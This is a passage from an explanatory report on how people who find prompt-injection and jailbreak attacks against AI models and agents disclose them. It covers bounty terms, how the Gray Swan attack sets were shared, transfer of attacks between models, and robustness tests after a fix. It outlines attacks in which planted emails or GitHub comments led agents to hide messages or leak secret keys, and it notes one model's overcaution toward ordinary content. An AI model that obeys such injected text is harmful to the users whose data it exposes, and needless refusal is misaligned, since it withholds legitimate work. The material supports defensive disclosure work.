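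They argue that this abandons what coordinated disclosure achieved. An ordinary embargo lasts a few months and lets a researcher alert other affected parties. These NDAs require silence indefinitely, and it's unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model is vulnerable to the same prompt. They also keep governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. Some capable researchers will refuse to sign and may then publish without warning anyone.

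Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a jailbreak posted before it is fixed could help someone make a weapon. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic already offers terms close to these for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing, and it's too new to show whether such terms attract more reports or cause more leaks.

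The published terms for injection reports are looser than those for weapons-related jailbreaks, so the complaint only partly applies to them. In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone about a flaw until the company gives written permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for giving that permission, so a researcher whose report is handled slowly could wait as long as someone under an NDA.

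OpenAI has become less specific about when finders can publish. In April 2023, it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Its November 2025 policy sets no number of days. Finders stay quiet while OpenAI works on a fix, then agree a timeline with the company (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour but doesn't mention prompt injection, so a finder should ask which terms apply to it.

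### Why companies turn reports away

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give for excluding some AI flaws. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta cited results that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI cited problems it can't fix directly. GitHub accepted some low risks to keep its product useful. Others wanted proof of real harm, or considered the behaviour normal for a language model.

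The argument about the user's own session doesn't apply to injection, since the victim is someone else, but the other objections do. In a good report, the finder can answer doubts about reproducibility with a count of successes and failures, and doubts about harm with a recording of what happened to the test mailbox. If the developer thinks the problem has no fix, the finder can do little except suggest one outside the model.

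Google also argues that content problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and asks people to report them through buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they couldn't explain the method behind it, and nobody acknowledged the report. They suspect that companies also fear liability, because a record of known risks could help someone who later sues. Their evidence is indirect. They cite warnings from legal scholars and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill that would have limited such liability.

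The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have advised companies on how to run such programmes. Their advice is mainly about safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks, but it draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest in attacking agents, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice, which is to define the programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers.

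The two agencies also warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. They left some of the hardest questions open, including how public a programme should be and how to judge severity when nobody knows where the model is in use. Severity is easier to judge for someone who has attacked a finished product. The person with the newsletter can describe the mailbox, the assistant's permissions and the missing message, whereas someone who jailbreaks a bare model has to guess what others will build with it.

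### What happens after a report

In the study closest to the newsletter case, Wu and colleagues tested 63 email assistants with messages that imitated technical notices from the mail system. They hijacked all of them, usually within two attempts. They then notified 67 vendors, the makers of the 63 assistants and of four frameworks.

| Vendors | Told | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 |
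| Email assistants | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

Fewer than a third of the assistants' vendors acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 entries in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, but the flaws were still unrepaired when the study came out, so the researchers withheld the entry numbers and the vendors' names. Their summary doesn't date the reports, so readers can't tell whether the vendors were slow to act or had only just heard about the flaws. People who use these assistants can't find out from the study whether theirs is affected.

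The large companies do reply, but may fix less than the finder hoped. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two Johns Hopkins University researchers developed an attack called Comment and Control. They planted text in GitHub titles and comments that made coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub leak secret keys. All three companies eventually confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

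| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one tool and expanded its security documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | Classed the problem as a known limitation of the design |

Guan thinks the weakness remains in each case, because the agents still read strangers' text on a machine that holds secrets. He didn't try to get past Anthropic's fix, so his view of that product is a judgement about its design.

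The Next Web adds that Anthropic received the report in October 2025, rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, and paid in November. The payment looks odd given that rating. A rule in Anthropic's May 2026 policy, which sets $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change, may explain it. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the problem, then paid in March.

None of the three published an advisory or a CVE entry. For a hosted assistant that can be defensible, because the company fixes its own servers and customers have nothing to install. OpenAI generally doesn't issue CVE entries for such flaws. But projects on GitHub often stay on the same version of a tool until someone updates it. Their owners needed to know that the old version was dangerous, and software that checks for known flaws couldn't flag it without an entry.

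Lbath and colleagues measured how long vendors took to repair flaws in ordinary software, but no comparable record exists for injection attacks. Their study examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and gives vendors 120 days to repair them. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers were faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026.

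Waiting to report does more harm when repairs are slow. The estimate of user harm above assumed a one-month repair. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a month, six months of silence then added 1.92 months of exploitation. With a four-month repair, the same silence adds 2.98 months, assuming the fix stops all exploitation. Silence adds six months to the end of the period before the fix, and with a slower repair those months come later, when someone else is more likely to have found the attack.

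### The flood of AI-written reports

Even a good report may now have trouble reaching a person. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product reports through its bounty for open-source software after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had been warning about the problem since March, when it complained of invented or trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

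Other companies have kept their bounty programs open but restricted access. Apple capped the number of open reports in August, and *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) raises the concern that credible reports will wait behind worthless ones. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a private one in July. Such limits could favor a researcher the company already knows, with an ordinary attack, over a newcomer with an excellent one.

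Anthropic still accepts public submissions, but it requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI pays more for a report whose demonstration works reliably. Two of the policies Piao and colleagues studied address researchers' use of AI, and at least one requires researchers to disclose it. Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of whether requiring proof reduces the volume of reports.

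Maintainers were more likely to fix flaws when the sender had selected and checked the reports first. They fixed between 58% and 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that did this, but between 5% and 26% of those that large automated programmes sent in bulk. Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, 165 (5%) had led to a fix by November 2026, compared with 25% of the reports that a security firm reviewed first. The programmes looked at different software and at flaws of different severity, so checking may account for only part of the gap.

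The careful notes described earlier are the newsletter holder's best way to get a report through the queue, provided the report opens with what the attack does to a user. Twenty wordings of the same trick belong in one report, because Anthropic pays once for several flaws with the same cause, and someone who submits them separately will look like the automated senders that companies are trying to keep out.

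Waiting also risks losing the bounty, because Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report of a flaw. If a holder keeps the newsletter for next year's test, someone else may report the flaw first.

### Whether the law requires a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts reporting duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not on people who find flaws. A manufacturer with reliable evidence that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the Act as adopted, these duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027.

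A report about the newsletter wouldn't start the 24-hour clock by itself, because a test on the holder's own mailbox isn't a criminal attack. The clock could start if the report led the developer to search its logs and find real victims. The Act covers a product and the remote services it needs to work, so it probably covers an assistant installed as an app but may not cover one that exists only as a website. A finder may also report a flaw voluntarily to a national response team.

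Finders have more to fear from laws against unauthorised access to computers. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow their rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Only 9% of the policies that don't mention AI cited a specific law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges, and a separate email provider whose service the test used could still sue.

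Anthropic presumes good faith if, among other things, a researcher tests its systems solely to find flaws and report them to Anthropic. Someone who develops an attack in order to keep it for measurement doesn't obviously meet that condition. They may therefore lose some legal protection by keeping the attack, even where no law requires them to report it.

### Terms to settle before submitting

The finder has the most freedom before sending the attack, since the developer can't forget it afterwards, but bounty programmes don't let finders negotiate terms. Anthropic's safe harbour applies only to unconditional reports, so a finder can ask Anthropic about timing in advance but can't withhold the attack until satisfied with the answer. A finder who needs firmer terms can seek a separate agreement or report through CERT/CC, which has its own publication schedule.

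A publication deadline matters most, because the developer may never fix a flaw that it regards as part of the design. Ninety days is a familiar period and close to the repair times that Lbath and colleagues measured. The finder could allow more time if the fix requires retraining, and less if criminals are already using the attack. The first message should state the date as a plan, not a threat.

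The terms should specify what the finder may publish, since a company may agree to one kind of publication and not another. The product's name, the version, the success rate and the date of the test give an attacker little help. A description of the technique helps more, and the newsletter's full text gives an attacker the complete attack. A finder could ask to publish the results on the deadline whatever happens, the technique once a fix is out, and the full text only if the developer agrees. The finder should also ask whether the company will publish its own advisory.

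Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies but asks them not to reveal the flaw in its own product. The holder can therefore tell a second developer that the newsletter works on that developer's assistant, without adding that it also works on Claude. Anyone who submits a report gives Anthropic full rights to use it, including sharing details with third parties to address vulnerabilities. After that, a tester can't assume that any developer's next model was built without knowledge of the attack.

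Permission to retest should cover new wordings of the attack as well as the original, and should allow the finder to publish the results. The finder should also ask what the developer changed and whether it used the report's text in training, because a later test is hard to interpret without the answers.

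## Dividing a large attack set among companies, governments and the public

Someone with one newsletter attack can agree on disclosure terms with one developer, but Gray Swan had 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models from nine companies, and many of the attack texts worked on several companies' models. It had to decide who should see each text, knowing that any company that received one would be able to prepare for it, which would make the text a poorer test of that company's models.

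### Who received which attacks

Gray Swan's partner companies received the complete attack data on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full dataset. The public received a test kit with the scenarios and the judging software, plus 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The kit leaves out the other attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark on request, so an outside developer can get a score without seeing the attacks.

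Dziemian gives a reason for each share. Companies can train their models against the attacks, the two institutes can run the whole benchmark without Gray Swan's help, and the attacks a company hasn't seen keep later results meaningful. Gray Swan also sells attack testing and monitoring for agents, so it has a commercial interest in a private stock of working attacks.

The benchmark contains 2,679 of the successful attacks, with up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among their partners. Applied to the benchmark, their rule would give these shares:

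| Company | Attacks on its own closed models | With the 957 on open-weight models | Share of the benchmark | Kept from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 587 | 1,544 | 58% | 1,135 |
| Anthropic | 337 | 1,294 | 48% | 1,385 |
| OpenAI | 272 | 1,229 | 46% | 1,450 |
| Meta | 0 | 957 | 36% | 1,722 |

Each company received a different part of the attack set, so a fair comparison of Anthropic's models with OpenAI's would have to use the 1,113 attacks that neither company received. Only 526 attacks, the ones that broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, stayed hidden from all four partners. If Google and xAI also received the attacks on their own models, no attack is new to all six companies, and no part of the benchmark can rank their models on equal terms.

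The 464 participants also know the attacks they wrote. Gray Swan can withhold its copies, but it can't make the authors forget theirs.

### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran the whole benchmark on 15 models: the 13 from the competition, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before it answers. Four can't read images, so the researchers tested those only on the 2,449 attacks from scenarios in which the agent doesn't operate a screen. The experiment took about 39,000 runs.

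The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, but only 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. It also mattered a great deal which model an attack had first broken:

| Model the attack first broke | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
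| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had beaten a robust model worked on almost all other models, while those that had beaten a weak model worked mainly on other weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough against less robust models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern in an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models. Gray Swan therefore had reason to expect that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 would work on other models.

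The choice of scenarios may explain part of the asymmetry. In the two main rounds, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, presumably the easier ones, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The Opus attacks may have done well on other models partly because they came from scenarios where most models are weak. Participants could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model to the next, which would inflate the transfer rates. Whatever the explanation, the attacks still worked on the other models.

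### Did the other companies find out?

Under the rule, Anthropic would receive the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5. These attacks had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, so roughly 19 to 36 of them also worked on each one. The counts are approximate because the text-only models faced fewer attacks. In one Arena scenario, which closely resembles the newsletter example, a marketing email makes an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. If an email like that worked on Opus 4.5 and then on GPT-5, OpenAI would have wanted to know.

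Dziemian and colleagues don't say whether they shared the transfer results. The rule would cover a Claude attack rerun on GPT-5 if the rerun could count as attack data on an OpenAI model. But they ran nearly every attack on every model, so this reading would have given each partner nearly the whole benchmark and left almost nothing to hold out. If they had shared only the successful reruns, they would have held back mainly failed attacks, which make a poor test. OpenAI has described receiving the attacks that targeted its own models, which fits a narrower reading that excludes reruns. Most likely the partners didn't receive the attacks that had broken a competitor's closed model, even where Gray Swan knew that those attacks worked on their models too.

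It is even less clear what the remaining developers received. Dziemian and colleagues promise the data to the competition's partners, and their list of partners, which may be incomplete, doesn't include Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Google's researchers have since reported how newer Gemini models handle the Arena's attacks, so Google had some access by then, perhaps through the offer to run the benchmark on request. Alibaba's American competitors received every attack on Qwen3 VL, while Alibaba itself may have received only the 95 that Gray Swan published.

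The case for publishing the attacks would be stronger if they had worked on real products, not just in simulations with the companies' extra filters off. A criminal would have to find out which tools and messages a real agent uses and adapt the attack text to them. Gray Swan can fairly say that it found weaknesses in models but didn't prove that anyone's mailbox was at risk. But the companies are best placed to check whether the same texts get past their filters, and they need the texts to do that.

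Secrecy also improves the test more for some companies than for others. The attacks kept from Anthropic are those that first broke other companies' closed models, and no group of them worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. Anthropic's best model was therefore likely to score well on them from the start. The attacks kept from OpenAI and Amazon include those that first broke Opus and Sonnet, which makes the test hard but leaves the two companies without some of the attacks most likely to work against their users.

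### The 95 published attacks

Dziemian considers the 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL safe to publish because none of them worked on a closed model. The reruns tried each attack once per model, and ten of the models were closed. An attack that works 5% of the time on each closed model would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing on all ten. The results show that these attacks aren't reliable against closed models, but some may occasionally work.

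The criterion also leaves out people who run agents on Qwen3 VL. Each of the 95 attacks succeeded against that model at least once, and Alibaba can't update copies that people have already downloaded. But anyone with a copy can search for new attacks on it privately and indefinitely, so publishing the 95 helps criminals less than it would with a closed model. Publishing them also gives the people who run these agents real attacks to test their filters on.

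### What other collections hold back

The security company Lakera also withholds the attacks that work most widely, but it chose them differently. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game in which 947 people attacked simulated AI applications. Some attacks were injections, and in others the player typed directly to the model. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran each successful attack on all seven models in the game, then picked the 210 with the best average results for a benchmark called b3.

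The public b3 collection leaves out those 210 attacks to avoid spreading the strongest ones and to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks score 0.56 on average and the public ones 0.18. The public collection is therefore a much easier test than the one used for the published ranking.

Zou and colleagues built their Agent Red Teaming benchmark from 4,700 attacks and planned a private leaderboard to prevent overfitting and misuse. The organiser of a private leaderboard runs hidden attacks on each model and publishes only the scores. A company may learn that its agent often fails but get nothing it could use to fix the agent. Zou and colleagues also planned to publish the benchmark's "test cases", but they don't specify whether these include the attack texts. If they do, developers could train on them, and the leaderboard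 would lose most of its value as a test of unseen attacks.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has recently taken a stricter approach to jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 12 jailbreaks built on known techniques. They withhold the prompts, the templates and the code that generates them, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to inspect. They also consulted industry partners before publishing. The consortium's related safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public set that developers can practise on and a private set that MLCommons uses for grading.

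Outside inspection matters because a private test can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports an audit of a prompt injection benchmark in which 39 of the 43 attacks had never reached the agent but were still counted as attempts. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it did so for the user's own task. On one set of recorded runs, this second mistake raised the measured success rate from 1.2% to 21.7%. Readers couldn't have spotted either problem from the published percentages. Gray Swan gave the full Arena data to two government institutes, which at least allows someone else to look for such errors.

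Shaw has published the test software but is withholding the full attack sets and the results for each scenario until the final version of the paper is out. Shaw wants to let others reproduce the work without exposing the attacks too early. But the delay depends on a publisher's schedule, so it could end before any developer has fixed anything. Little harm seems likely in this case, because only one of the 43 attacks in Shaw's corrected test worked on GPT-5.6 Terra and none worked on a small Llama model. Once the attacks are public, though, they can no longer serve as unseen tests of later models.

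*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) is a small study of jailbreaks in which an AI attacker held 15 conversations with three leading models, and four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts from the public because their exact wording could help attackers, but offers them to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the vendors either, because the attacks used familiar approaches, such as presenting a request as academic work, and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

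If the exact wording of an attack is useful enough to attackers that the public shouldn't see it, it is probably useful to the developer as well. Withholding it from the developer matters less for a jailbreak than it would for an injection attack, whose victim did nothing wrong. If a well-known injection technique still works on an email assistant, the assistant's developer needs to know that the existing defence has failed.

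### Telling many companies at once

Security researchers handle flaws that affect several vendors through a routine called multi-party disclosure. The finder privately tells every company whose product is affected, with one publication date for everyone. Each company can repair its product as soon as it can, but none publishes before that date, because an early announcement would expose the customers of companies that haven't finished their repairs.

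The finder may still tell one company first, for instance to confirm that the flaw is real. It also makes sense to start with a company whose repair will take longest or will protect other companies' products. If the newsletter worked on a dozen assistants built on the same model, the model's developer would be a good company to tell first, because it may need months to retrain the model, while the sellers of the assistants could add a filter in days.

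McDonald and Bar Or (2025) followed this routine with a flaw in AI chat services, described in *Whisper Leak*. They could often guess a conversation's topic from the size and timing of its encrypted messages. In June 2025 they began notifying what they count as 28 providers, though the number of separate organisations may have been smaller, because the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosting companies. They delayed publication until November.

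| Company | Fix in place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The common publication date kept these companies from delaying publication indefinitely, but their users were still exposed in November, when McDonald and Bar Or published the method and code to reproduce it.

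A fix can reveal a secret attack before its planned publication date. McDonald and Bar Or cite a change in OpenAI's public code as an example of the new protection, and they had already viewed that change by 12 September, about two months before they published. The risk is lower with injection attacks because outsiders can't easily tell what a company has added to a model's training data.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo (an invented figure), and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 10% for five recipients, 20% for 11 and 43% for 28. Telling one more company, even one with only minor exposure, therefore slightly raises the risk to the users of all the others.

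CERT/CC can coordinate a disclosure among many vendors, but AI researchers seldom use it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The paper also compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The finder has to contact each company and fill out its form. One form asks for as many as 53 pieces of information and another for seven.

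FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, replaces these forms with a single one that has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It uses the models named in the report to suggest developers, coordinators and databases that may need a copy, then sends the report to those the finder selects. By default, it doesn't store reports, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

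The tool makes reports easy to send, but the finder or a coordinator still has to get the recipients to agree on a publication date. Some possible recipients are incident databases that publish what they receive, so a finder who wants an embargo should leave them out at first. The finder should also check that a bounty's confidentiality terms allow reports to other companies.

Companies can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Anthropic could have used this agreement to pass the 44 Opus attacks on to Google, OpenAI and Amazon. It isn't publicly known whether it did, and the survey by Longpre and colleagues gives little reason to assume so. DeepSeek, Moonshot,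 Alibaba and xAI weren't members, so the agreement didn't entitle them to a warning.

### What each extra recipient costs the test

McDonald and Bar Or could notify everyone because they weren't keeping their attack as a test. Gray Swan's attacks became less useful as tests with each company it told. An attack can still test companies that haven't seen it, but a ranking needs attacks that are new to every company in it, so sharing an attack with even one of them can make it unusable for the ranking.

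Warning the other affected companies would have meant sharing the 44 Opus attacks. These make up only 1.6% of the benchmark, but they are the most likely to work on the next generation of models, so the benchmark would have lost a disproportionate share of its difficulty. Gray Swan could have shared 22 of them, chosen at random, and kept the rest, but its result for this group would have been much less precise.

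Gray Swan could also put a time limit on the secrecy. Dziemian and colleagues plan a new competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. If Gray Swan gave the old attacks to every affected company when each new set arrived, it could first test the companies on attacks they hadn't seen, then let them make repairs about three months later. That delay is close to the 90 days that researchers often allow for ordinary software.

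The delay would still put users at risk. Suppose that criminals don't have the technique yet, that a repair takes one month and stops all exploitation, and that others discover the technique at a rate of 10% a month. Waiting three months before reporting would then add about 0.66 months of expected exploitation. At a rate of 50% a month, which may be more realistic for a general technique that competition participants already know, the wait would add about two months.

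## Measuring robustness after the attacks have been reported

If Gray Swan gave every affected company the attacks that work on that company's models, Gray Swan would need other evidence of how well next quarter's agents resist prompt injection. A tester can record some of that evidence just before sending the report and collect the rest afterwards, from new attacks or from people who can write them.

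### A last measurement before the report

The newsletter is still an unseen attack until its holder reports it. Before then, the holder should run it on every assistant it might affect, along with competing products and any older versions still available. The holder should run all these tests within a few days of each other, since two assistants tested a month apart may give different results only because one of them changed in between.

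Testing one newsletter on five assistants, 20 times each, takes 100 runs. Testing 200 attacks this way would take 20,000 runs, so whoever holds the set might run every attack once and repeat only a random sample to see how reliable the results are. If an attack has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each month, and a repair takes one month and stops all exploitation, delaying the report by three days adds about seven hours of expected exploitation. If criminals are already using the attack, the delay adds the full three days.

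The holder then writes down the attack text, the product versions, the dates, the scoring rules and the result of every run, and makes no further changes to this record. Readers will later want proof that the record existed before the developer repaired the product. The holder can't publish the record yet because it contains a working attack, but can publish its hash.

A hash doesn't reveal the file behind it, but anyone who guesses the contents can check the guess by hashing it. A newsletter is short, and someone who suspects a particular trick could try millions of wordings. The holder can prevent this by adding a random value before hashing:

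*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the record, *r* is a random 256-bit value, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-3. Someone who guesses the record exactly would still have 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r* to try. The holder publishes *c*, sends the report to the developer, and releases *m* and *r* when the embargo ends, so anyone can recompute the hash. Hashing each attack separately, with its own random value, lets someone with many attacks reveal some while keeping the others secret.

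If the newsletter worked on several companies' assistants, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for a separate report to each of them.

### What the hash proves

Anthropic already uses hashes this way for ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 it knew of thousands of flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, more than 99% of which maintainers had not yet patched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents describing some of these flaws and attacks. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

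Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure. Each hash covers a document in a fixed format, with a description of the flaw, its location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the demonstration. Until the maintainers receive a report, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic normally publishes the document so anyone can check it against the hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, so readers can count the ones it has withdrawn or not yet opened. The listed contents don't include a random value, but a long technical description is much harder to guess than a newsletter.

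The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public. An outsider can rely only on the public date, so the newsletter's holder should post the hash somewhere that other people keep dated copies, such as a public web archive.

The number of hashes doesn't show how many separate flaws there are, either. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to be duplicates of one another.

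A hash also proves nothing until someone reveals the text it was made from. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written about three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, counted ten findings that were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day limit had passed. Garrity also found that the disclosure policy allowed so many exceptions that the real deadline was unclear. Anthropic has since unsealed many more entries.

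Once the holder reveals the hashed newsletter, readers will know that it and the claimed results existed by a certain date, but not that the runs happened as described. Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could even be empty. The developer can supply some of the missing evidence by reproducing the attack before fixing the vulnerability and publicly confirming the result.

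The holder might also have tried 30 newsletters and reported only one. To rule this out, the holder can publish a hash of the full list of attacks before the first run and reveal the list later. The hash can't prove that the developer had never seen the attack.

### Using the reported attack to check the repair

After the developer announces a fix, the holder runs the newsletter again with the same mailbox and the same scoring. Suppose the attack worked in 12 of 20 runs before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards. The 95% interval for the new rate goes from zero to 16%. The interval for the old rate started at 39%, so the assistant has clearly changed. To bring the new upper limit below 4%, the holder would need about 100 failures in a row.

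A test can also fail to measure robustness because the attack never reached the agent, as Shaw found with most of the attacks in one benchmark. The holder should check that the assistant opened the newsletter email. If the attack still succeeds against an older version of the assistant in the same set-up, the test probably works.

Close variants show how far the repair extends:

| What the holder changes | What a renewed success would suggest |
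|---|---|
| The wording | The developer blocked a text but not the technique |
| The location, such as a calendar invitation | The repair covers only one way into the assistant |
| The goal, such as archiving the manager's message | The repair protects only the summary |

The test should also include ordinary newsletters, since a developer could stop the attack by making the assistant ignore every newsletter. Models can become too cautious. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 internally, staff complained that it was oversensitive to suspected injections.

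A perfect result is evidence only about the repair, because an assistant would pass whether its developer had blocked this one attack or rebuilt the whole product. The holder's variants don't help much to distinguish these cases, since the developer may have trained on thousands like them. But the test is easy to run, and the holder can repeat it whenever the developer changes the model, in case the weakness has come back.

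### Keeping the environment secret instead of the attack

A report has to include the attack but not the whole test. The holder can demonstrate the newsletter attack in a throwaway mailbox and keep the real test mailbox private, including its messages and its user's requests. A month later, someone can write new attacks for the private mailbox. By then the developer will know the reported attack but can't have adjusted the assistant to that mailbox. CAISI similarly held out user tasks when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

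A tester can also rely on skilled attackers. Reporting what they wrote yesterday doesn't stop them from writing something new tomorrow.

Anthropic combines secret environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to test it. Its browser test has 129 environments that it kept out of training. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the injection had succeeded. The first two columns below are for models without extra safeguards, and all rows except one are for models that reason before they act.

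| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken | Environments broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 98 of 129 | 7 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

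Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and at least once in 81 of the 129 environments (63%). If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts per environment would have produced at least one success in about 126 environments. The successes were therefore concentrated in the 81 environments, where about half the attempts worked.

Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 failed in almost the same number of environments, but Opus 5 failed about four times as often per attempt. The rate per attempt matters more to a user who will receive one hostile email, and the share of environments more if the attacker can keep trying.

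Reasoning made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack here. Dziemian and colleagues found the reverse for Kimi K2: 30% of the Arena's attacks succeeded against it with reasoning on, and 35% with reasoning off. A tester who compares two versions of an assistant should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both.

The results with safeguards are reassuring, although zero failures in 129 environments would still be compatible with failures in almost 3% of similar ones. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic runs the test on its own models. Keeping the environments out of training doesn't stop staff from using the scores to choose between versions, and Anthropic used the same 129 environments again for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic also doesn't specify which models the red-teamers targeted when they developed the attacks. If they worked on older models, the newer ones had an advantage. An independent tester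 with private environments and new attacks could avoid both problems.

### A live bounty as a measurement

In a live bounty, people attack current models for prize money while the organiser counts their attempts. Participants write their attacks during the test, so nobody has to keep a secret stock of them, and the organiser can report every success as soon as it comes in.

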